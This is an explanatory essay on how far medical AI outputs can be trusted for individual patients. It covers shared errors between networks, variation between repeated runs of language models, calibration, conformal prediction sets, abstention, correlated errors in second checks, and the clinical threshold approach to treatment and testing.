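Their figures also suggest that shared errors are common. On the chest X-rays, even the best network of one design got 16.4% of its answers wrong, but two networks of that design disagreed on only 2.7%. Each answer was a yes or no about a finding such as fluid around the lungs, so two networks disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong on 16.4% of answers, each is wrong alone on about 1.4%, and both are wrong together on the other 15%. Comparing the two would therefore miss more than nine in ten of each network's errors. The same calculation for the breast ultrasounds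 (11.5% errors, 10.6% disagreement) gives a little over half.

Shared errors are to be expected because the networks learned from the same images and labels. Before training, the researchers changed every "uncertain" label to a yes for three of the findings they tested and to a no for the other two, so all 50 networks learned from the same guesses. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the test labels. The X-rays come from CheXpert, where Elangovan and colleagues found images on which five radiologists split three to two.

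Developers can have several networks vote and pass disputed cases to a person, which is a form of abstention. This catches errors that depend on a network's starting numbers, but not errors that all the networks make.

### The same language model, asked twice

A trained image classifier normally gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so disagreements appear only between separately trained classifiers. A language model can give different answers to the same question because it writes by repeatedly choosing the next word at random from the likely ones, as *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* explains.

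In spring 2025, Landon, Savage and colleagues gave six language models four hospital cases, five times each (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). One patient with heart failure had a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. Four models mostly recommended a transfusion and two mostly recommended waiting, but two of the six departed from their usual answer in two of the five runs. In another case, the models split three to three on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Only OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, gave the same recommendation in all five runs of each case.

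If a model recommends a transfusion 60% of the time, two doctors who each ask it once about the same patient will get opposite advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The variation is less alarming because Landon and colleagues chose cases that have no single correct answer and on which doctors also disagree. But a doctor who asks only once won't know that the decision is close, and no model's output indicated how uncertain the cases were.

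Newer models still vary between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five identical runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on questions about patients' records. The model's score on a question was the same in all five runs for 70.5% to 84.5% of questions, depending on the test and the set-up. On one test, its score stayed the same for 80.9% of questions but its answers stayed the same for only 70.8%, so for about one question in ten the answers changed without affecting the score.

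An unchanged score can hide more serious differences when a model acts instead of answering questions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested software agents that order tests and drugs through a simulated hospital record system. They ran one small model five times on each task under identical conditions, at a setting that allows more random word choices. The model ordered something in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the set of orders varied between runs. On 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. The benchmark still failed all five runs on 22 of the 43 tasks. Because this model passed only 18% of its runs, the rates don't carry over to other systems, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge.

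Developers can remove much of this variation. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash assign an urgency level to each of 499 emergency patients twice, with randomness set to its minimum, and the level changed for only 2 of them. Instructions also affect consistency. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model that searched the web changed its urgency rating across ten runs in 13 of 50 scenarios, while a system built around clinical guidelines was right in all ten runs for 47 of the 50.

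A model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), for 77 of 200 exam questions, a small model called Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer however the researchers phrased the question. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that an agent got the diagnosis wrong in all five runs for 31 of 225 cases. Asking a different model may not help. According to *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), several models that read the same misleading document can arrive at the same wrong answer.

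A less consistent model can be the better one. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested each version ten times on each of 45 cases. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong every time on 22 cases and inconsistent on 5, while the newer o4-mini-high was wrong every time on only 4 but inconsistent on 20. Someone who asked the newer version several times would have seen its answers vary on most of the cases it could get wrong.

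### Good for the population, unstable for the patient

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit to the population is enough to justify using it, even if its estimates for individuals are unreliable and an equally useful model would recommend the opposite for some patients.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 women with ovarian tumours have cancer, and doctors without a model would send 240 of the 300 to a specialist cancer surgeon. Models A and B would each send 270 of the 300, with the same number of false alarms as the doctors. Both models would send the same 255 women, A would send another 15, B would send a different 15, and neither would send the last 15. A hospital that buys either model helps 30 more women, so it should buy one. But whether the 30 women whom only one model would send get the right operation depends on which model the hospital buys.

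But the reply holds only for a model shown to be useful. In the ovarian study, the typical model trained on 10,000 patients was somewhat better than giving every woman the cancer operation, but the worst models were clearly inferior to that policy. A good average AUROC for models of this kind doesn't show that the hospital's own model is useful.

If the model has passed that test and its calibration holds locally, a doctor can tell the woman with the 8% estimate that about 8 in 100 women with results like hers have cancer. The doctor can add that other good models might give a different figure, and that 8% is close enough to the threshold that one of them could recommend the larger operation. For a woman with an estimate of 70%, the exact figure may be just as uncertain, but the advice is less likely to change.

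The doctor shouldn't present 8% as a measurement of this woman's own risk, whether or not such a risk exists. If the developer supplies a narrow confidence interval, such as 6% to 10%, it probably covers only estimation uncertainty. The doctor also can't use the 39 points from Leuven as a margin of error, because the range varied widely from woman to woman, and finding this patient's range would require building the other models. These limits don't justify telling the woman to ignore the estimate, since her doctor's unaided guess may well be less reliable.

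Lockfisch and colleagues worry that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. That seems too strong, because patients consent to surgery based on biopsy diagnoses, which can also depend on which pathologist reads the slide. But a patient has good reason to want to be told that their case was close to the threshold if knowing this would change their choice.

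## Can calibrated probabilities, prediction sets or abstention give a guarantee for one patient?

A system could warn the doctor about a close case by reporting a probability, listing several plausible diagnoses, or declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Statisticians have proved guarantees for some of these methods, for example that a list will contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but the 90% is a rate over many patients. There are also proofs that nobody can turn it into a useful rate for each patient without assuming something about how patients resemble one another.

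### A calibrated model can still be useless

A model is calibrated if, for every probability *p* that it reports, a share *p* of the patients who receive that probability have the condition:

P(ill | reported probability = *p*) = *p*

So 8% of the women given an estimate of 8% should turn out to have cancer, as should 70% of those given an estimate of 70%. This requirement has to hold separately for each probability, so it is stricter than Höltgen's condition, which only requires the predictions to add up to the right number of events.

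In the first section's example, 50 of the 1,000 patients were ill. A model that gives every patient a 5% risk, without using their data, is perfectly calibrated because 5% of them are ill. But a doctor can't use it to decide whom to treat. Its AUROC is 0.5, since every ill patient ties with every healthy one.

A model that used the flags from that example to report 32% for flagged patients and 0.6% for the rest would also be calibrated. Its Brier score would be better (0.036 compared with 0.048), because that score improves when a calibrated model separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

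*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Anthony Kelly, 2026) says that calibration helps users gauge whether a system "knows when it knows". The 5% model is a counterexample, since it is calibrated but has no information about any individual patient. However, the paper also lists the AUROC among the evidence that hospitals should demand, and this would expose such a model.

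To check whether an estimate of 8% is right to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 700 patients who had all received that estimate. They usually group similar probabilities instead, such as everything from 0% to 10%, and compare the average probability in each group with the share of patients who were ill. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. It can be small even if the probabilities are too high for some patients in a group and too low for others.

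### How well medical models state their own confidence

A language model can state a confidence along with its answer. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested these stated confidences in two small open models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The table gives results for one, Google's MedGemma, before and after they trained it to state its confidence better. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

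| Question set | Version | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Original | 70.5% | 15 points | 0.63 |
| OmniMedVQA | Retrained | 80.5% | 18 points | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | Original | 45.5% | 45 points | 0.53 |
| PMC-VQA | Retrained | 46.3% | 10 points | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | Original | 23.8% | 66 points | 0.49 |
| MedXpertQA | Retrained | 23.4% | 18 points | 0.51 |

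On the hardest questions, the original model was right less than a quarter of the time. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 89%. A doctor who trusted that figure would expect about one answer in ten to be wrong, when more than three in four were.

Retraining reduced the calibration error on those questions from 66 points to 18, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.5. The model's stated confidence fell but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose to 0.93 only on OmniMedVQA, the source of the training questions.

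Another method in the comparison, SteerConf, prompts the model for its confidence several times with different instructions and combines the replies. On OmniMedVQA it had a calibration error of only 5 points but an AUROC of 0.69. Senoglu and colleagues explain that the confidence scores from methods like this can cluster around the model's average accuracy, which is a milder version of the problem with the 5% model. A buyer who compared only calibration errors would prefer SteerConf to the retrained model.

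Both models are small by current standards, and the tests used exam-style questions, so larger commercial systems may do better with real patients. But a hospital should want evidence of that before its doctors rely on a chatbot's stated 90% confidence.

### Listing every plausible diagnosis

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's probabilities, without correcting them, to build a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which works with any model.

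Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each of seven skin diagnoses a probability. The hospital also has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses, which the developers didn't use in training. It wants to give each patient a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses, that includes the right one for 90% of patients.

1. For each of the 99 patients, the hospital takes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
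2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it scores all seven diagnoses in the same way, as if each were the correct one.
4. It keeps every diagnosis with a score at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, that means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 70% for a common mole, 20% for melanoma and 10% for everything else, the prediction set is "mole or melanoma". If it gives 96% for a mole, the set is just "mole".

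The proof that this works is short. Add the new patient's score for her true diagnosis to the other 99, and there are 100 scores. If she is just another patient like the 99, her score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest (ignoring ties). The set contains her true diagnosis whenever her score is one of the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90 in 100. In general, the guarantee for *n* calibration patients and an error rate α is

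P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Nothing in the argument depends on the model being any good. With a bad model, the sets are longer or less relevant, but they still contain the right answer 90% of the time. Somebody could even ignore the patients and list all seven diagnoses for a random nine in ten and none for the tenth, which would also achieve 90%. (The "known diagnoses" in step 1 are labels, so the sets inherit any mistakes in them.)

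The argument depends on the new patient being like the old ones. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order. It fails if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see sicker patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The prediction sets met their target on new images from the same source but missed it on images from two other clinics. They also missed it when the researchers changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics fixed the first problem, but each new clinic would have to collect and label its own images.

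### One hospital calibrates once

The 90% is an average over new patients and over which 99 patients the hospital happened to calibrate on. If those 99 were unusually easy to diagnose, the cut-off will be too strict, and the sets will miss the right answer too often for as long as the hospital uses that cut-off.

*Coverage* is the share of future patients whose prediction sets contain the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) both give a formula for how coverage varies between calibration sets. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution if no two scores are equal, with a mean of 90 / (90 + 10) = 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage will be between about 83% and 95% for 19 out of 20 calibration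 sets, and a hospital won't know where in that range its own coverage is.

The Beta distribution appears because the cut-off is the 90th smallest of 99 random scores. This is easier to check by hand with only 10 calibration patients, where the cut-off is the largest of the 10 scores. Coverage is then below 85% if all 10 scores come from the easiest 85% of patients, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue and found that 19% of their 10-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The average coverage over all the sets was above 90%, as the theory predicts.

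They point out that the usual guarantee would match a clinic's results only if the clinic kept recalibrating with new patients, which few could do. The shortfall disappeared when they used 200 images. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 cases, which put coverage between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time.

A hospital with few patients can also choose a more cautious cut-off, using the formula in Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. If our hospital used the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that its coverage was below 90% would be about 2.5%. But its sets would be longer, giving doctors more diagnoses to consider for each patient.

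### Too many moles, too few melanomas

Even with a million calibration patients, a hospital would know only its average coverage, which is how often its prediction sets contain the true answer. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and whose ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. As with an accuracy figure, that 95% could still include a group for whom she is always wrong, such as patients under 25.

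This average is *marginal coverage*. The patient would presumably prefer *conditional coverage*, which requires the prediction set to contain the right answer at the chosen rate among patients with exactly her features:

P(true answer is in the set | features = *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every *x*

Mehrtens and colleagues used a public collection of skin images with seven diagnoses. They trained networks that were right about 78% of the time and calibrated them on 500 images. The resulting prediction sets met their overall coverage target. But coverage was above the target for common moles, which are frequent and mostly harmless, and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma, which can kill.

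This is roughly what you would expect from the procedure, because common diagnoses supply most of the calibration scores and so largely determine the cut-off. If moles are easy to recognize, they can account for far less than their share of the permitted misses, which leaves more for the other diagnoses.

Average coverage can be even more misleading when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a system has a coverage target of 90% and its prediction sets are "ill", "healthy" or "ill or healthy". It could give a single correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10%, and a single wrong answer for 10%. It could also give both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for 10%. Coverage is 90% in both cases, but in the second, every single-answer prediction is wrong.

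That second system is an artificial example, and in the skin experiment the single-answer sets exceeded the coverage target. But Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's own confidence scores, not to the conformal guarantee. They object to studies that keep only single-answer sets and treat them as especially trustworthy. When they reduced the seven skin diagnoses to "benign" and "malignant", most of the sets contained both, so they included the right answer but didn't help anyone decide whether to operate.

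### Why no method can promise 90% for everyone

Vovk proved, in a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman, that better engineering cannot solve the problem of conditional coverage. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for each patient's exact features, whatever the population is like. For almost any patient whose exact features nobody else shares, the method must then include each possible diagnosis at least 90% of the time. With seven diagnoses, the average set would contain at least 6.3 of them. A method that ignored the scan and left out each diagnosis at random 10% of the time would give the same guarantee.

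The proof relies on the fact that the data can't rule out an unlucky exception. A woman's skin image is not identical to any other image. The hospital's records may fit a world in which lesions like hers are harmless moles, but they fit almost equally well a world that differs only in that everyone whose image is nearly indistinguishable from hers has melanoma. Such patients are so rare that none of them is in the records. The guarantee must hold in both worlds, and the data don't show which one she lives in, so the method must include melanoma at least 90% of the time in both. The same argument applies to the other diagnoses.

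When the prediction is a number instead of a diagnosis, such as the fall in blood pressure, a method that guaranteed conditional coverage would have to give ranges that were infinitely long on average.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement: 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of all patients, however the group is defined. An easy way to meet this requirement is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of patients would then get a wrong range, and even if all of them belonged to the same 10% group, that group's error rate would be 5%. But 99.5% ranges are usually very wide, and they proved that no method that meets the requirement can make them much narrower.

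Both results are about guarantees that hold without any assumptions about the data. If researchers assume that patients with similar features have similar outcomes, they can get close to conditional coverage with enough patients. Doctors routinely make that assumption, and it is often reasonable, but it fails when a rare melanoma looks almost exactly like a mole.

The proof also doesn't apply when many patients have identical features. A model that uses six yes-or-no facts can distinguish only 64 types of patient, and a large hospital could calibrate each type separately. The guarantee would then apply to the group of patients who share those six facts, and a seventh fact might divide that group again, which is the reference class problem. Even with perfect conditional coverage of 90%, one in ten patients exactly like this one would get a prediction set that omits the right answer.

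### Guarantees for chosen groups

Vovk also showed that the guarantee can hold for each of several groups if they are chosen in advance and calibrated separately. His example is a system with a 5% error rate that is wrong about 10% of men and no women. Both men and women could reasonably object to the 5% figure. A hospital could instead calibrate the system separately for men and women, giving each group its own cut-off.

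It works for diagnoses too. To decide whether to include melanoma in a new patient's set, the hospital compares her melanoma score only with those of past melanoma patients. At least 90% of people with melanoma will then have it in their sets, averaged over calibration samples as before. This would correct the problem in the skin experiment, but it would also add melanoma to the sets of more people who have only a mole.

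Like sensitivity, though, this guarantee is about patients who have melanoma, and the doctor knows only what is in the set, not who has melanoma. The chance that a patient has melanoma when the set leaves it out still depends on how common melanoma is.

Coverage is hardest to guarantee for rare groups. A hospital needs at least nine melanoma patients to calibrate for 90% coverage of melanoma, because with fewer it would have to include melanoma in every prediction set. With exactly nine, there is a 13% chance that coverage for melanoma is below 80%. Combining seven diagnoses, two sexes and six skin types makes 84 groups, and 99 patients in each would be more than 8,000 patients. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a developer with that much data might do better to use it to improve the model.

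Newer methods are meant to find the risky patients without a list of groups. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found that ordinary prediction sets miss the right answer most often when a model is confident and wrong. They therefore set different cut-offs depending on the model's confidence and on a "trust score". To get this score, they divide the distance from the new image to the nearest training image with a different diagnosis from the predicted one by the distance to the nearest training image with the predicted diagnosis. If the model predicts "mole" but the nearest melanoma in the training data is closer than the nearest mole, the score is below 1 and the prediction is suspect.

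This generally made coverage more even on four large collections of everyday images. It also improved coverage across skin types on a collection of skin photographs, although the method had no information about skin type. Kaur and colleagues don't claim exact conditional coverage, which would contradict Vovk's theorem. A melanoma that looks like a mole in every respect the trust score measures would still get a high score.

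Hospitals can also test whether coverage is uneven, using a method from *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). They record whether the prediction set for each test case contained the right answer, then train a second model to predict this from the case's features. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no model can do better in the long run than predicting 90% every time. If the second model does better on cases it wasn't trained on, some kinds of patient have lower coverage than others.

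For example, suppose coverage is 98% for half the patients and 82% for the other half. Predicting 90% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0900, and predicting each half's true rate gives 0.0836. The difference is 0.0064, or 0.08 squared, because each half's coverage is 8 percentage points from the 90% target.

The method gives only a lower limit on the unevenness. If the second model finds no pattern, there may be none, or the model may be too weak or the test set too small to find it. A test set with three melanomas is unlikely to reveal a problem with melanoma. Finding a pattern is more useful, because the hospital then has evidence of a problem and can look for the patients it affects.

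### Declining to answer

With *abstention*, the system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a doctor. The threshold determines how many cases it answers and how many of its answers are wrong. Here is an invented but fairly typical example with 1,000 cases:

| The system answers when its confidence is | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Cases passed to a doctor |
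|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| At least 80% | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | 150 |
| At least 95% | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 400 |

Raising the threshold reduces the system's errors but sends more cases to the doctor. At the 95% threshold, she gets 400 cases, and the system would have been right about 318 of them. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurate she is on those cases, which are probably hard for people too. If she is wrong about 20% of them, she makes 80 mistakes. With the system's 18, the total is 98, almost the same as the 100 the system would have made alone. If she is wrong about 10%, the total falls to 58.

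The last 18 errors get through because the system was confident about them. Its confidence could still be well calibrated, since an error rate of 3% is what you would expect from answers with at least 95% confidence. If the model gives a melanoma a 98% probability of being a mole, any threshold up to 98% lets the answer through. A hospital could raise the threshold to 99%, but it would pass many more correct answers to the doctor, and the model might still give some melanomas 99.5%.

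Developers can guarantee a maximum error rate among the cases a system answers, which ordinary conformal prediction can't do for single-answer sets. Mehrtens and colleagues tested a procedure that uses calibration data to choose a threshold above which accuracy should meet a target, with a chosen level of certainty. Being stricter helped only up to a point, because too few calibration cases remained above the threshold to support a strong guarantee. By the rule of three, a system that is right about all 100 calibration cases above the threshold could still have an error rate of about 3%.

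Another option is to run several models and answer only when they agree. The networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained give a rough idea of how much this helps. Calculating from the error and disagreement rates in the previous section, for one network design:

| Images | Rule | Cases answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasounds | One network | 100% | 11.5% |
| Breast ultrasounds | Two networks must agree | 89% | 6.9% |
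| Chest X-rays | One network | 100% | 16.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Two networks must agree | 97% | 15.5% |

Sending 11% of the ultrasound cases to a doctor removes a good part of the errors. The rule hardly helps on the X-rays, because the networks mostly make the same mistakes.

Larger groups of networks abstain more often. Lockfisch and colleagues also compared groups of ten with one another on the images both groups answered. On the abdominal scans, two single networks of one design agreed 95.9% of the time, and two groups of ten agreed 97.5%. On the breast ultrasounds, agreement for the same design was 90.0% between single networks and 87.9% between groups of ten. So requiring ten networks to agree doesn't always make the answer more stable, at least not in a test of 156 images.

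### Knowing where to look

Defenders of these methods could accept all of this and still argue that they help doctors. If a model outputs only "mole", the doctor can't tell whether it gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Angelopoulos and Bates value prediction sets partly because a set's size indicates how uncertain the model is. Senoglu and colleagues argue that software saves a doctor no time if she has to verify every answer, whereas a useful confidence score would let her concentrate on the doubtful ones. Anthony Kelly adds that passing uncertain cases to people can protect patients from misleading outputs and make doctors less likely to rely too much on the system.

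The abstention example supports them. Suppose a doctor has time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers. If she picks them at random, she can expect to see 40 of the 100 errors. If she checks the 400 least confident answers, she sees 82. This benefit requires neither a guarantee about a particular patient nor calibration. The confidence scores only have to be lower, on the whole, for wrong answers than for right ones. MedGemma's scores on the hardest questions did not meet this condition, so a doctor who used them to choose which answers to check would have done no better than chance.

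For the patient given a 20% probability of melanoma, the set "mole or melanoma" could lead to a biopsy that the label "mole" alone would not. This advantage probably justifies the extra effort for a hospital that can calibrate on its own patients and check melanoma separately. If a patient has melanoma but the system gives it a probability of only 2%, the set is "mole", which gives her doctor no more warning than the label alone. It may give less, if the doctor takes the single answer as a sign that the system has ruled melanoma out.

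## What can be checked when the answer is unknown, and when is a check worth it?

When the software returns only the label "mole", a doctor can still look at the lesion again, ask a colleague, order a biopsy, inspect what the software used, or see the patient again in three months. Even a biopsy can be wrong, so each check only changes the probability of melanoma. How much it changes depends on how accurate the check is and whether it tends to fail for the same patients as the software.

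### Kinds of check

Looking again without the software is the easiest check, but a doctor who already knows the software's answer may find it hard to form a fresh opinion. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists who used AI missed the diagnosis in 35 of 920 readings, and the AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35. The 19 errors came from only six cases, and in four of those cases pathologists found the carcinoma when they read the slides unaided.

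A colleague may notice something the doctor overlooked. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 situations in which at least five radiologists contradicted the software, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. But few doctors can ask five colleagues, and one dissenting opinion is weaker evidence. A colleague who has seen the software's answer may also be a less independent check. When the radiologists in this study used the AI, their agreement with one another on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement), perhaps partly because they were all following the same software.

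Another test often gives stronger evidence because it uses different information. An MRI scan may show a tumour that overlapping tissue hid from both the radiologist and the software on an X-ray. A further test is especially useful when the doctor and the software disagree. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, a radiologist and an AI model judged from CT scans how far 46 cancers had spread. They agreed on 35, correctly on 33 of them. The reported error counts imply that for the other 11 cancers, the radiologist was right on 5, the model on 4, and neither on 2. Since there was almost no basis for believing one over the other when they disagreed, the researchers suggest an MRI scan for such patients.

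Inspecting the inputs can reveal that the software used a blurred image or last year's blood test, which is a good reason to distrust the output. Sound inputs don't show that the output is right, however. Some systems also supply an explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Reddy, in *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, gives the example of a model that correctly reports a pneumothorax while its map highlights the edges of nearby ribs. The model may have been right by chance and could be wrong about the next image. A map can also point to disease when the score is low. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a model gave one cancer a score of only 0.087, but its map highlighted an area that overlapped the tumour. Only experiments with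 doctors can show whether such maps help them catch errors.

One way to check a diagnosis is to wait and see how the disease develops. If a spot on a scan hasn't grown after six months, it is less likely to be an aggressive cancer. This may be better evidence than another opinion, but waiting would be reckless if a pneumothorax is suspected.

### Checks that share mistakes

In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the system flagged 140 patients and 45 of them were ill, so a flagged patient has a 32% chance of disease. Suppose all 140 have a second check with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and that its errors are independent of the system's. This means that it is just as likely to find an ill patient whom the system flagged as one whom the system missed, and just as likely to clear a healthy patient in either group. The average results are:

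| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Second check positive | 40.5 | 9.5 | 50 | 81% |
| Second check negative | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 | 5% |

Now suppose the second check makes exactly the same errors as the system. It is positive for all 140 patients, and 32% of them are ill, so the doctor learns nothing from it. The second check is still 90% accurate, so she could not have detected this problem from its accuracy figure.

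Real checks probably lie somewhere in between. If the second check copies the system's answer for a random half of the patients and is independent for the rest, a positive result raises the probability only to 45%. A negative result still lowers it to 5%, because a copied answer always matches the system's. So when a doctor suspects that the software influenced a colleague, she should give little weight to the colleague's agreement but take disagreement seriously.

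Language models can copy doctors too. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which a customized chatbot gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's. In a later analysis of 58 cases from this trial, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), the chatbot gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Clinicians scored better with the chatbot in either order than with conventional resources, but a chatbot that has been shown the doctor's diagnosis is a poor test of it.

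Even checkers who never communicate can fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The evidence from mammography is mixed. In the study with the saliency map, the AI did poorly on 7 of 30 cases and most radiologists were wrong on 6. Only one case was in both groups, which is about the overlap expected if their errors were independent. But Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

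They therefore want hospitals to count shared errors before adopting a language model. In their invented example, a hospital reviews 1,000 cases and finds that only the clinician was wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Clinicians were therefore wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), about half the actual number.

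They suggest one possible limit, which is to reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. That seems too strict, since the model in the example was right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong. The limit is also hard to test. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because smaller audits leave too much uncertainty.

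A second AI model is an inexpensive check, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a broad multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

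AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI-written note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They cite a test of eight ways of using language models to judge clinical notes. The models detected added or altered facts well, but did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from one with a fact removed.

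### Treating without being sure

A doctor doesn't need certainty to act. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* illustrates this with a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. Suppose the drug kills 1% of people who take it without having a heart attack, and lowers the death rate by 3 percentage points among those who are having one. The treatment threshold is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. By this rule, a doctor should treat a patient with a 32% chance of a heart attack, even though the patient probably isn't having one.

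The threshold can be much higher or lower for other treatments. Mandell suggests that doctors might give a safe antibiotic for a dangerous infection at a probability of 30%, but remove a lung for suspected cancer only above 95%.

### When a check is worth its cost

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended this reasoning to tests. A test can help a patient only if its result could change what the doctor does. Abdelqader and colleagues apply the same idea to AI tools, and would first ask which decision a tool changes.

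Suppose treatment does 1 unit of harm to a healthy patient and 3 units of good to an ill one. If the doctor treats all 140 flagged patients, the net benefit is 45 × 3 − 95 × 1 = 40 units. If she treats only those who also test positive on the independent second check, it is 40.5 × 3 − 9.5 × 1 = 112 units. The check spares 85.5 healthy patients a harmful treatment but leaves 4.5 ill patients untreated. The net gain is 72 units, or about 0.51 per flagged patient, so the check is worthwhile if its expense, discomfort and risk together come to less than that per patient.

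Delay can be a large part of a check's downside. If waiting for the result reduced the benefit of treatment from 3 units to 1, checking first would yield only 40.5 − 9.5 = 31 units, and the doctor should treat everyone immediately.

In general, for a patient whom the doctor would otherwise treat, a check is worth doing when

(1 − *p*) × specificity × *H* − *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *B* > cost

For a patient whom she would otherwise leave untreated, the condition is

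*p* × sensitivity × *B* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *H* > cost

If the check costs 0.1 units, these formulas give Pauker and Kassirer's three zones. Below a probability of about 7%, the doctor should neither check nor treat. Between 7% and 67% she should check, and above 67% she should treat without checking.

For a flagged patient, the same check gives a probability of 5% if negative and 81% if positive, so it is useless when the treatment threshold lies outside that range. With a very safe treatment whose benefit is 30 times its harm, the threshold is about 3%, so the doctor should treat even after a negative result. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and she should withhold treatment even after a positive result.

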